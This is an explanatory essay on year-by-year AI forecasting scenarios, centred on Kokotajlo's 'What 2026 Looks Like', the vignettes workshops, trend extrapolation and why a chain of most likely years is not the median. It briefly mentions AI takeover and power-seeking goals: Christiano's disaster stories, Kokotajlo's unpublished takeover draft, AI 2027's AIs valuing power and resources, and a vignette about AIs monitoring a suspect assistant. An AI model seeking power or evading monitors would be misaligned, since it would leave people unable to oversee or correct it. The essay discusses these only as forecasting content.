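# Forecasting AI progress by writing one most likely story, year by year

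## Where the method came from and the ideas it rests on

*What 2026 Looks Like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is a forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) written as a story that covers 2022 to 2026, year by year. Daniel Kokotajlo published it on 6 August 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who work on the risks of AI. He was then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how future technology could cause suffering on a vast scale. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first was true, and continued in the same way for later years. He tried to make the story as realistic as he could, meaning that he knew of no similarly detailed account that seemed clearly more plausible to him. A copy on another forum still has the original title, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*.

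### The basic terms

Suppose a homeowner is about to refit her kitchen and wants to know when it will be ready. She could make a *probability forecast*, which states the chance that a defined event happens by a defined date, such as a 60% chance that the kitchen is ready by the end of week six. Or she could write a *scenario*, which describes one way that events could go. In hers, the builder strips out the old units, finds damp in the wall, waits a fortnight for it to dry and finishes in week seven. AI forecasters call a whole path of events like this a *trajectory*, to distinguish it from the state of the world at one date, such as a finished kitchen in week seven. A *vignette*, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues used the word, is a short, concrete, plausible future history whose author wants criticism of its realism and does not care about its literary merit.

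*Conditioning* means taking something as true before judging what comes next. The homeowner at first gives a 30% chance to finishing in week four. If the builder then finds damp, that chance falls to nearly zero and the probability shifts to later weeks. A storyteller makes the same adjustment for imagined damp. If she puts it in week one of the story, she treats it as a fact when she writes week two.

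The *mode* is the single most likely value, and the *median* is the value that the outcome is as likely to exceed as not. Suppose the homeowner gives a 30% chance that the work ends in week four, 15% for each of weeks five to eight, and 10% for week nine. Her mode is week four, although she thinks it 70% likely that the work ends in some other week. Her median is week six, because the running total passes 50% that week, rising from 45% to 60%. Both numbers describe a single quantity, here a date, and it is much less obvious what the median of a whole story would be.

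### How people discussed AI's future in 2021

In 2021, people who worried about advanced AI mostly argued over when it would come, how suddenly it would arrive, and what it would do to economic growth.

The first of these is *AI timelines*, a person's estimates of when AI will reach stated levels of ability. The best-known figures came from a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research project that gathers evidence about the long-term effects of AI. Grace discussed the survey with Filan (2021) in *10 - AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, an interview published two weeks before Kokotajlo's story. Her team wrote to researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and about a fifth replied. The team mainly asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They fitted a curve to each person's answers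 and combined the curves, which gave a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. When they asked instead about the automation of all occupations, the answer was roughly 120 years.

Grace pointed out that those figures varied with how the question was worded and who answered it. People asked for the year by which the chance would reach a given level gave dates roughly a decade earlier than people asked for the chance by a given year. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to match humans in about 30 years, and those from North America in about 74. Kokotajlo's median at the time was far earlier than any of these, around 2029. A gap of three decades between two medians shows that people disagree, but it gives them little to argue about, because neither date comes with an account of the events leading up to it.

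A second way to describe AI progress was by its effect on economic growth. Kokotajlo's December 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* collects several examples. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable, so an economy growing at 3% a year would grow at 30%. David Roodman had built a model of world output over the very long run in which growth leads to faster growth, so that output becomes infinite at a finite date, with a median of 2047. Kokotajlo calculated that this would put transformative AI at about 2037, but added that Roodman would probably not want anyone to use the model that way.

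The third argument was about *takeoff*, the passage from AI about as capable as people to AI far beyond them. Takeoff is called slow or fast depending on how long this passage lasts. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, had also defined slow takeoff in terms of economic growth: world output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the normal rate for the world economy, so even a slow takeoff by this definition would be a drastic change.

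AI Impacts approached the question through history. Grace and her colleagues measured how long machines had taken to progress from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players, and found about 38 years for draughts, 30 for chess, 30 for Go and 21 for the video game StarCraft. Image recognition took perhaps three years to make the equivalent progress, though Grace told Filan that the human baseline there was very hard to establish. They also searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and found ten clear cases in which a single advance brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. This evidence bears on whether a fast takeoff is likely, but it gives almost no idea of what a fast or slow takeoff would be like to live through, or what a government or a company would be doing in its third year.

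Kokotajlo had two complaints about this. In the 2020 essay, he called economic growth overrated as a measure because AI could take over before output accelerated at all. In 2021, he complained more broadly that most serious conversation about the future "takes place at a high level of abstraction", citing discussions of GDP acceleration, when transformative AI would become affordable, and whether one AI project or several would come out on top. He considered vignettes a neglected complement to more abstract discussion, and did not propose giving up probabilities.

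Grace had reached a similar view after years of work on the dates and speed of AI progress. When Filan asked which question AI Impacts should most hope to answer over the next ten years, she said that better timelines might not help people much in deciding what to do, since they amounted to about one bit of information. She said people were picturing quite different things: AI systems stealing everything, a single system that takes it all at once, or AI corporations that compete one another into oblivion. Getting the details of such scenarios down "would be pretty good", she said, though she added that this was what seemed good to her that day and not a settled opinion.

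Kokotajlo quotes a request from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, as one of his reasons for writing. Shlegeris wanted someone to write a trajectory giving world GDP in every year from now until an "insane intelligence explosion", with a description of what the world is like in each of those years. He did not know how to write even one that was plausible and self-consistent, except for a ridiculously fast takeoff. A very fast takeoff is easier to write because the world stays more or less as it is until the last moment, whereas someone who expects a slower one would have to describe the years of change in between.

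Kokotajlo met the request only in part. He describes every year and forecasts some numbers. For 2023 he gives models of about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns in training), and for 2024 he gives a figure for the computing power used for the largest training run. But he gives no GDP series. He says that any effect of AI on GDP is too small to detect in 2024, and that AI products have still not accelerated world growth in 2026. These are forecasts too, though much looser than what Shlegeris was asking for, and leaving out the series is a reasonable choice for someone who thought GDP a poor guide to AI.

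Christiano's stories about how AI might end in disaster were the closest precedent, and Kokotajlo had heard from various people who found them helpful. One follows a world in which AI systems run factories, investment funds and armies that have grown so complicated that people can judge them only by results. In the end, the sensors meant to detect trouble fail without leaving a trace, and people are dead or powerless. In this story, the technical problem is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than Christiano thought likely. He guessed that it lay somewhere around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

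Kokotajlo wished these stories had dates, durations, or any numbers at all. In notes after the story, Christiano wrote that going from a somewhat strange world to a complete transformation could take anywhere from 3 to 30 years, and that the plot would be much scarier at a faster pace and much less scary at a slower one. Without numbers in the story itself, readers would have trouble telling which pace to imagine, so they could hardly object that a step comes too soon.

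### The AI Impacts workshops and the Vignettes Project

Before his own story appeared, Kokotajlo had spent some months trying to get other people to write such stories too. The idea came from John Salvatier, one of Grace's co-authors on the survey. After a small trial "Vignettes Day", Grace and Kokotajlo organised a two-day online workshop under the name of AI Impacts, held on 25 and 26 June 2021. Kokotajlo announced it on 15 June in *Vignettes workshop* (2021). His employer, the Center on Long-Term Risk, supported the work.

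The plan was for participants to try to write plausible future histories, read one another's, criticise the implausible parts, amend and repeat. Kokotajlo gave sample criticisms, such as "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" For a story in which twenty nations promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI, his example was to ask why they would and how. Participants didn't need literary skill, or even realistic views to begin with, since they would write down what they had and improve it. People could also come only to criticise. The fourth step was for participants to understand their own views better, and the last, optional step was to add the finished vignette to a shared collection. So the organisers cared at least as much about how writing helped the writer as about the finished text. Kokotajlo drafted the first half of *What 2026 Looks Like* at the workshop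 and the second half, which he found more difficult, afterwards.

In October 2021, on the page for the *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), AI Impacts set out what the effort was for. It listed five purposes:

- to check that abstract views about AI have plausible concrete versions, especially the supposed routes to human extinction and the proposed routes to safety;
- to develop better intuitions by thinking scenarios through concretely;
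- to notice themes that recur across stories and deserve broader thought;
- to fill out the space of plausible scenarios, so that people's thinking about the future is less biased;
- to keep a collection for others to use.

One good story is enough for the first purpose, at least when the question is whether a view can be made concrete at all. The third and fourth purposes need many stories, the more varied the better.

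The method had also become a little more formal since June. Writers draft a vignette, ask for comments on its realism, revise it, and repeat the last two steps "until realism critiques subside". This stopping rule has an obvious weakness, because critics may stop objecting when the story is sound, but also when they are tired or share the writer's assumptions. A vignette that ten machine learning researchers have accepted may still describe a government in a way no civil servant would find realistic. The rule does remove mistakes that the reviewers can see, which is probably most of the benefit available for a first draft about 2024.

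AI Impacts also acknowledged that participants chose their scenarios with "no particular systematic method" for getting an unbiased selection. The collection therefore can't be used as a sample for estimating how likely different outcomes are. If seven in ten stories ended in catastrophe, that would mostly reflect what the participants wanted to write about, and would be weak evidence of the chance of catastrophe.

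*Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021), the AI Impacts collection, included drafts from the project, other works whose authors wanted to understand the future of AI, and mainstream entertainment. A work generally qualified if enough of it was plausible, or "correctly evocative", to be worth considering. Readers could sort the entries by theme (such as "failure modes"), by kind of scenario (such as a fast takeoff, a government project or the emulation of human brains), or by a rough recommendation score that combined realism, ease of reading and how well the piece brought out some useful intuition.

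Two vignettes from that year show the range. A reader posted a short one in the comments on the workshop announcement. In it, AI learns to produce irresistible ideologies on demand. Research decays as ideologues crowd out the researchers, small civil wars break out, and the technology for making new ideologies is lost. Technical progress then stalls for many years, until people become immune and scientific thinking can return. The story has no dates. Grace wrote one about Pepi, an assistant the size of a hockey puck that appears in 2025 and makes suggestions to its owner all day. People come to suspect that Pepi has aims of its own, so they set thousands of other AI systems to watch it and one another, with rewards for reporting misbehaviour. After the opening date, the story is about that one arrangement and whether it could last.

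Neither piece needs to be likely to be useful. The first follows a single worry a long way, and the second makes a single safety proposal concrete enough to attack. AI Impacts could keep both, along with a fast-takeoff story and a slow-takeoff one, and contradictions between them wouldn't matter. Kokotajlo's task was different. Wherever events could go several ways, he had to pick the one he found most plausible and carry its consequences into every later year, even where, as he admits, what he had written seemed implausible and he could think of nothing better. He fully expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

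## Writing the story one year at a time

Only a few lines of *What 2026 looks like* explain how Kokotajlo wrote the story one year at a time. He planned to continue until it reached a final state, such as extinction or utopia, but he posted the first five years early so that readers' comments could help him with the later ones. The story and his later remarks also show much of how he got from one year to the next.

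### From one year to the next

Kokotajlo started from the AI of August 2021. The best-known language model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released a year earlier and which could continue any text a user gave it. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he worked forward by asking what the obvious next step would be. Once a model predicts text well, developers can train it to produce text for people, as a chatbot. Next, they can have it write long notes to itself before it answers. Then they can build systems in which several models call on one another and check one another's work. He named these systems "bureaucracies", and developers now call them agent frameworks.

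In the story, these steps take years. In 2022 people pay for chatbots that are fun but erratic, and programmers build the first bureaucracies, which aren't much use yet. In 2023 investors pour money into these apps, though most don't work. In 2024 some begin to work, but models that write notes to themselves still get distracted and drift into gibberish. In 2025 researchers train a whole bureaucracy to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts do. In 2026 companies use the technology developed for Diplomacy to make AI assistants that can do serious economic work.

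Kokotajlo could write the 2026 entry in that form only because he had already decided what happened in 2025. He was asking what 2026 would be like if the previous four years had gone exactly as he had written them, which is narrower and usually easier than asking about 2026 with no such assumption.

His predictions about computer chips show the same thing over a longer period. In 2023 the giant models use up a significant fraction of the output of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. The shortage eases in 2024 because manufacturers have had time to build new factories. Then the assistants of 2026 bring in so much money that demand for chips again exceeds what the factories can make. Someone forecasting 2026 chip supply directly from 2021 would probably not have predicted this second shortage, because it depends on a product that doesn't exist in the story until 2026.

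*Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* (2024) describes a later workshop that used this kind of conditioning to review scenarios. Participants wrote scenarios in five stages, ending with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and reviewed them in groups of three. Reviewers considered when they would expect superintelligence if a colleague's scenario had come true up to a given stage. If two reviewers assume the same first three stages and still give very different dates, they disagree about what follows from those events, whether or not they find the events plausible.

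A year-by-year forecast can go wrong from the start if the writer doesn't know enough about the present. Kokotajlo had written that the chatbots of 2022 would have only a few applications, though people would pay for them because they were fun. The day after posting, he learned that the chatbot market in China was already worth $420 million a year and had 10 million active users. He added a note to the 2022 entry with these figures and an estimate of about $2 billion a year for the world market.

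### The test of plausibility

Kokotajlo counted his story as realistic if he knew of no similarly detailed story that seemed clearly more plausible to him. Without the requirement of similar detail, he could always have found a more plausible story by being vaguer, because "AI improves in 2024" is more likely to be true than any version with numbers in it. Because a rival had to be clearly more plausible, he could keep his story when the two were about equal, instead of rewriting it forever. The standard depends on one person's knowledge and imagination. It also only compares stories with each other, so a story can meet it and still be very unlikely.

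He held his critics to the same standard, writing that anyone who later treated the story's mistakes as evidence against his judgement should produce their own trajectory from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. This is a fair test of skill, since a more detailed story has more chances to be wrong. It is less helpful to a reader deciding how far to trust the story, because hardly anyone else was writing such trajectories in 2021, and the best of so few may still be poor.

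While writing, he kept asking himself "but actually though, what would really happen in this situation?" The question is meant to stop a writer from habitually putting down the kind of thing that happens in stories about AI. He says asking it made "painfully obvious" how little he knew about the future.

Often the question had no good answer, so he kept an event he found implausible and moved on. This is sensible, because he had to settle on a version of 2024 before he could write 2025. But every later year then treats the doubtful event as fact, just like the events he was confident about. He rarely marks which events he doubted, so a reader can't tell whether he believed in the chip factories of 2024 or had run out of ideas.

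In the 2024 entry, Kokotajlo predicts that most Americans will get their news from Twitter, Reddit and similar sites, where AI helps to spread political content. Katja Grace objected that this was probably an exaggeration, since many Americans over 40 get their news from television, radio and print. He kept the sentence and added her objection beside it, commenting that he expected social media to be more dominant by 2024 but didn't know whether it would pass 50%. He didn't apply her objection to later entries, although the propaganda he describes in 2026 would presumably have less effect if many Americans still watched television news.

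### Why he wrote forwards

Kokotajlo writes from past to future because most stories are written the other way. An author starts with an idea of the ending and arranges events to reach it, whereas reality "isn't trying to entertain anyone or prove a point in an argument."

The homeowner with the unfinished kitchen could easily make this mistake. If she starts with a birthday party in the new kitchen in week five and works back, she will write about a builder who turns up every day and finds no damp. Each event is possible and seems consistent with the next, but she has chosen them because they lead to the party, and she never asks how often builders find damp. Someone who wants to warn the world about AI can do the same with a catastrophe, by giving every company a careless director and every government a reason not to intervene. Writing forwards avoids this because the author has to justify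 each event by what came before it, rather than by what it makes possible later.

Some people deliberately work back from an ending. The research organisation RAND (2025), reporting on a workshop in Washington, describes *backcasting* as an openly normative method in which participants imagine themselves in a future they want and describe paths that could lead there. It can help them think of actions to take soon. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since written a scenario about an outcome it wants. *AI 2040* (2026) describes a world in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the group presents it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Unlike a forecast, such a scenario doesn't need to describe the most likely path, only one that is possible and worth taking.

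A writer can work forwards and still have an ending in mind. Kokotajlo's median was around 2029, so he already expected drastic change within a few years of 2026. He later said that the way the story had developed made an AI takeover look imminent, and that one happens in his unpublished draft of 2027. Writing year by year may have led him to that ending. But the beliefs behind his median also shaped each year of the story, so the agreement between the story and the median is weak evidence for either.

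The same difficulty arises in a later scenario, *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and repeated the process. They say they were not trying to reach any particular ending, but on the second pass they knew where the first had led. They also added another branch, from roughly the same premises, to show a more hopeful outcome. Because they chose that outcome before writing the events, the branch has less protection against the bias Kokotajlo had warned about in 2021.

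### Trends and inventions

After ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo commented on his own post, calling the trends and models underlying the story its "skeleton" and the story the flesh. The skeleton includes the size of models, the cost of training them and how much their abilities improve. The flesh includes a website where a million gamers play Diplomacy against AI, and a "Christian Coalition" of Mormons who build their own email, social network and payment system, which are full of bugs.

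Kokotajlo doesn't label which is which in the text. A reader can roughly tell by changing a detail and seeing how much of the later story must change with it. If the researchers in 2025 had chosen a different negotiation game, the assistants in 2026 would be the same. If a different religious group had built its own internet, or none had, he could still have written that online life was splitting into a few large ideological territories. But if training had not become cheaper after 2021, much of what happens in 2025 would need a new explanation.

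The Diplomacy episode also contains a claim about how AI would learn to act on its own. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had been thinking of two lines of research, language models and the game-playing systems of the 2010s, and had imagined developers literally combining them. He picked Diplomacy because it seemed like a game that a language model might manage. The choice of game is an illustrative detail, but the 2026 entry depends on the idea of combining the two. Kokotajlo had no trend to extend for that idea and reasoned instead about what developers could do with the technology they had, so a reader who disagrees needs a technical argument rather than better data.

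If a critic says that Mormons would never build a payment system, Kokotajlo could replace that detail in a sentence. An objection to the predicted fall in training costs is much more serious, because it affects every later year of the story.

### The size and cost of models

The size and cost of models are the easiest parts of the skeleton to check, because Kokotajlo gives numbers for them. He measures computing power in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer carries out.

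| Year of the story | Largest models | Cost or computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Similar in size to GPT-3 | No figure |
| 2023 | About half a trillion parameters | Hundreds of millions of dollars and a whole year of training |
| 2024 | Nothing substantially bigger | About 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest training run |
| 2025 | "Trillions of parameters" | $10 million for what would have cost $1 billion in 2020 |

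By 2024, the largest models in the story have about half a trillion parameters and have taken about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and, according to *AI 2027*, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The story's models therefore have about three times as many parameters and have taken about 170 times as much computing power, which is possible if they train on much more data. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token (a short piece of text or other data). By that rule, the models would need about 17 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times the roughly 300 billion used for GPT-3. Kokotajlo gives no figure for data, but his models learn from images and video as well as text, which makes an increase of that size easier to believe.

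In 2025, a giant model costs a hundredth of what it would have in 2020. Better selection of training data and similar improvements mean that it needs a tenth as much computing power, and better hardware makes each unit of computing power ten times cheaper.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published a report on when companies would be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. Kokotajlo says in a note that he is "basically just using" her forecast for the price of computing and for gradual improvement in algorithms. He thinks his story has both improving about 50% faster than she expected in the near term, and companies willing to spend a bit less.

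Cotra's assumptions, which Hadshar (2023) lists in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, allow a rough check of whether the hundredfold fall follows from this. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and the computing power needed for a given result halves every 2 to 3.5 years. Over five years, computing becomes 4 times cheaper and the amount needed falls by a factor of between 2.7 and 5.7, so the total cost falls by a factor of between 11 and 23. If both improvements go 50% faster, the factor is between 35 and 108. Kokotajlo's hundred is within that range, but close to the top. Cotra gave these rates for 2025 onwards, so applying them to 2020 to 2025 is only approximate.

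Cotra's estimate for algorithms turned out to be the weak one. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a look back at her report, quotes her warning that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her figures for spending and the price of computing were close to what happened, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% she estimated. A tenfold improvement in five years is about 58% a year, so Kokotajlo had adjusted her estimate in the right direction but not nearly far enough. An error in a borrowed trend carries into the later years of the story, where it is harder to see.

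The parameter counts are more puzzling. Kokotajlo writes that the biggest models have about half a trillion parameters in 2023, that nobody builds anything substantially bigger in 2024, and that in 2025 models are "trillions of parameters big already". Even two trillion would be four times the 2023 size, a substantial increase, and "already" suggests that it happened before 2025.

A footnote on dense parameters could explain the discrepancy. A dense model uses every parameter to process each token, while a sparse model uses only some of them, so a sparse model can have trillions of parameters and need no more computing power per token than a much smaller dense one. If the half trillion refers to dense parameters and the "trillions" to all parameters, the two figures agree. But he does not mention in the 2025 sentence that he has changed what he is counting.

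Alternatively, all the growth could happen in 2025. A hundredfold fall in cost over five years is a factor of about 2.5 each year, or a little over 6 in two years. A company that spent the same amount in 2025 as in 2023 could therefore afford to train a model four times larger on the same amount of data. This reading is consistent with the costs but not with the word "already".

Kokotajlo gave Collier a simpler explanation. He had seen in Cotra's work and elsewhere that companies were making models much bigger every few years, and he extrapolated that trend to get "trillions of parameters". He seems to have based the pause in 2023 and 2024 on what companies could afford and how many chips they could get. So he probably arrived at the two figures separately and did not compare them closely. Conditioning on 2024 should have led him to compare them, since a writer who takes that year as fact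 has to explain how the models of 2025 became so large. The mistake, if it is one, matters little to the story, because the 2025 entry is mainly about developers turning from making models bigger to making them run longer.

### Trends without sudden jumps

Very little in the story happens suddenly. Even the success at Diplomacy, which Kokotajlo calls a major milestone, follows "years of tinkering and incremental progress". He describes the propaganda and censorship of 2026 as natural extensions of trends that had been going on for years, perhaps decades, and that now seem to be accelerating.

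He does not present continuity as a rule, and his instructions don't forbid a sudden breakthrough or a war. The remark about natural extensions describes events in the story and isn't advice to other writers. Continuity is better understood as a feature of the text that the procedure encourages. In most years any particular shock is less likely than no shock, so a writer who always picks the most plausible next year will tend to leave shocks out. How much this hurts the forecast depends on how many shocks actually occur.

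Trends in a continuous story can still stall or reverse. Model size stops growing for a while because of cost, excitement about AI rises, fades and rises again, and the chip shortage ends and returns. Each change has a cause that the reader has already seen.

Gradual trends can also add up to drastic change. In his later comment on *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo suspected that many readers who expected advanced AI to take more than 20 years had found the story about right. He thought they had not noticed that its events, if they happened, would be strong evidence of much faster change. For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* relies heavily on extending straight lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, it has AI speeding up AI research, so it bends the lines upwards, and it warns that this later part is much less predictable.

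Kokotajlo has since described the earlier story as an extrapolation of fairly ordinary growth. Thane (2025), a LessWrong commenter, asked whether his advantage came from making unusually good predictions, or from watching the right things before others did and then making basic extrapolations. Kokotajlo replied that in his experience the second was the best way to achieve the first. He also recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had thought the story seemed about right when it came out. If his reply to Thane is correct, much of the skill was in choosing what to watch, which writing year by year does not teach.

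Forecasters also can't learn which trend to extend just by writing the story one year at a time. In the interview with Collier, Kokotajlo gave the example of economic growth. Economists who look at modern growth rates conclude that the economy can never grow by more than 10% a year. He looks at a much longer period, over which the growth rate itself has risen, and sees reason to think it could rise again. Both are extending a past trend, and he said people have to use reason and evidence to choose between them.

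The trends he chose to extend did not always continue. In 2021 he had the impression that many technology companies were openly left-wing and were using moderation to influence public debate. He assumed this would continue, that the companies would use AI to do it more effectively within five years, and that their opponents would build separate online spaces in response. He now thinks such moderation went out of fashion and some of the companies changed sides.

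## Why a chain of most likely years is not the median future

Kokotajlo first posted his story under the title *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. A single quantity, such as the date when AI overtakes people, has a median because its possible values can be ordered from earliest to latest. Whole futures cannot be ordered this way, because one may have more capable AI than another but a milder chip shortage.

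A future can be the median only when futures are ranked by a single measure. Suppose Kokotajlo had imagined a thousand futures and sorted them by the date of an AI takeover. The middle one would have the median date, but it might also include a war over Taiwan and be unusual in most other ways. Sorting them by the size of the largest model in 2026 would probably put a different one in the middle.

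### What a median future could mean

His instructions for writing the story don't mention medians, so readers have to guess what he meant by the title.

He could have meant the median of every quantity in every year, such as the median size of the largest model in 2023 and the median cost of training it. This works for sizes and costs but not for the choice of Diplomacy, because board games have no natural order. The medians may also be jointly impossible. Suppose the homeowner knows that exactly one of three jobs (the plumbing, the wiring or the floor) will overrun by two weeks, and thinks each equally likely. The median overrun for each job is zero, because each has a two-thirds chance of finishing on time. A schedule made of these medians has no overrun, which she knows is impossible.

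He could also have meant the story his procedure produced by choosing the most likely next year again and again. This doesn't always lead to the most likely story. Suppose there is a 60% chance that governments leave AI companies alone in 2024 and a 40% chance that they regulate them. Without regulation, three different versions of 2025 are equally likely, while only one is possible with it. A writer who goes year by year takes the 60% branch, picks one of its three versions and gets a story with a 20% chance. The story with regulation had a 40% chance, but to find it the writer would have had to think about 2025 before settling 2024.

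The most likely story also depends on how finely the writer divides the possibilities. Eli Lifland, one of the main writers of *AI 2027*, gave an example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team had to decide what the AI systems in the story would want. It chose to have them value, for their own sake, things that help with almost any aim, such as resources and power. Lifland recalled giving this goal a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to AI having the goals its developers intended, and 10% to each of seven other goals. If she compares all eight, the intended goals are the most likely. If she first asks whether AI will have the intended goals, the answer is no with 70% probability, and she then has to pick one of the other seven. Lifland said the team had tried to settle the high-level questions by what seemed most likely,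 and had then filled in details that it knew to be unlikely.

Or Kokotajlo may have meant his best guess, judging the story as a whole. Lifland described *AI 2027* in roughly this way, saying that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, without being "too normal", and hadn't worked out in much depth what they were optimising for. "Best guess" is probably the most natural meaning for the title of a forum post, but it is also the vaguest, since no calculation could show whether a story was someone's best guess.

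### Why the dates come out too early

Suppose AI has to go through five steps, one after another, before it can do some important kind of work. The most likely duration of each step is one year. A step can't take less than zero years, but it could take four or five if something goes badly wrong.

A common way to describe such a duration is the *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows the familiar bell curve. Two numbers define it: μ (mu), the middle of that bell curve, and σ (sigma), its width. The formulas are:

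- mode = exp(μ − σ²)
- median = exp(μ)
- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

If σ is 0.6 and the mode is one year, μ is 0.36. The median is then exp(0.36), or 1.43 years, and the mean is exp(0.54), or 1.72 years. Each step has roughly a two-thirds chance of taking between 0.8 and 2.6 years, which is a fairly ordinary amount of uncertainty for a technical project.

| | One step | Five times that value | Actual total for five independent steps |
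|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely duration | 1.00 years | 5.0 years | About 7.5 years |
| Median duration | 1.43 years | 7.2 years | About 8.2 years |
| Mean duration | 1.72 years | 8.6 years | 8.6 years |

A writer who gives each of the five steps its most likely duration, one year, predicts that they will all be finished in five years, more than three years before the median. The chance of finishing that soon is about 4%. A single step has a 27% chance of taking a year or less, and finishing in five years requires all five steps to average a year or less.

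Adding up the median for each step helps, but the total is still a year too short. A step can finish at most 1.43 years earlier than its median but several years later, and over five steps there will usually be at least one bad delay. Only means can be added without error, and the median of the total has no simple formula. A standard approximation, which treats the total as another lognormal with the correct mean and spread, gives a median of 8.2 years.

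The size of the gap depends on the assumptions. If σ is 0.3 instead of 0.6, the median total is about 5.7 years, so a writer who adds up the modes is off by less than a year. The steps may also be connected. If expensive chips slow down one step, they will probably slow down the next. In the extreme case, where all five steps always take the same amount of time and σ is 0.6, the most likely total is five years and the median is 7.2. The steps in AI progress are probably partly connected, since they share chips, money and researchers but each has its own technical problems. In all of these cases, the sum of the modes is less than the median total.

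### Why so little goes wrong

The same problem affects events that may never happen. Suppose ten possible shocks, such as a war, a financial crash or a ban on large training runs, each have a 15% chance of happening by 2026, independently of the others. Each shock is unlikely, so the most likely outcome is that none of them happens. But the chance of that outcome is 0.85^10, or just under 20%.

The most likely number of shocks is exactly one, with a chance of about 35%, while two or more together have a chance of about 46%. A realistic story should therefore include at least one. But each particular world with a single shock, such as a war and nothing else, has a chance of only 3.5%. A world with no shocks is more than five times as likely as any of these.

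Kokotajlo's test of plausibility makes this worse because it only compares one story with another. An uneventful story will seem more plausible than one with a particular war, one with the crash, or one with the ban. He would need to ask a different question, such as how many surprises five years usually bring, to notice what the uneventful story leaves out.

Lifland gave a similar example on AXRP. If something "super crazy" has a 3% chance of happening each month and the writer always chooses the more likely outcome, the story never includes such an event, however long it goes on. But after 23 months, at least one has more likely than not occurred. Lifland called such a story "a bit degenerate". He said the team had tried to avoid this in *AI 2027* and probably hadn't gone far enough, though he added that critics would have seized on any wild event they included.

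Forecasters knew about this kind of story long before 2021. In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener included what they called "surprise-free projections". Patheos' *What will life be like . . . in the year 2000?* explains that these projections are meant to hold if no surprises occur, not to promise readers that they won't be surprised.

Kahn and Wiener also wrote that the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, quotes this caveat but points out that the book has hundreds of statements that read most naturally as predictions. These include a list of 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by 2000. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates, but a panel of eight experts later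 judged only about 45% accurate. Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, but allows that some of the wording is ambiguous.

This record covers a list of technologies, so it provides little evidence of how well the surprise-free projections themselves did. It does show that a general disclaimer at the front of a book may barely affect how confident its authors are about the details. "Surprise-free" is still a better name than "median" for a chain of most likely years, because it makes clear that the writer has left out surprises.

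### Harms's criticism of *AI 2027*

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised both problems soon after *AI 2027* came out. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms (2025) agreed with much of the scenario, including its prediction of a strong chance that everyone would be dead within six years, and gave 2028 as his most likely date for humans losing control of the Earth. But he put "Mode ≠ Median" in a heading and warned readers not to treat the scenario's dates as the ones its writers expected.

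He supported this with forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people predict future events. On both, the distribution for the arrival of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, peaked in or at the very end of 2027 and had its median in 2031. That gap of three or four years is much wider than in the five-step example, where the most likely total is less than a year below the median. Forecasters on both sites therefore gave a good deal of weight to very long delays.

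Harms blamed the method of repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step, which leads to the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take by picturing it going to plan. His examples of what could go wrong included tariffs on AI chips, a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan and the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal. Some surprises would speed AI up, but he thought they couldn't do so by as much as others could slow it down.

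He called the scenario "unrealistically smooth" but saw that this was hard to fix. Adding a few strange events would make its overall strangeness more realistic, but those particular events would probably not happen. He also predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and wished its writers had warned about this more prominently.

Harms's own alternative version shows that even a large shock may not cause much delay. He thought China might well have at least blockaded Taiwan by August 2027, and gave the disruption to supply chains as one reason for slower progress that September. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the disruption would take time to slow progress, since companies would still have the chips they had already bought. Harms accepted this and became less confident about the slowdown. In a story that covers only two or three years,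 a late shock to chip production may not affect progress until after the story ends.

*AI 2027* makes this distinction in a note added in November 2025, which says that 2027 was its authors' modal year for AGI at the time of publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the April 2025 medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

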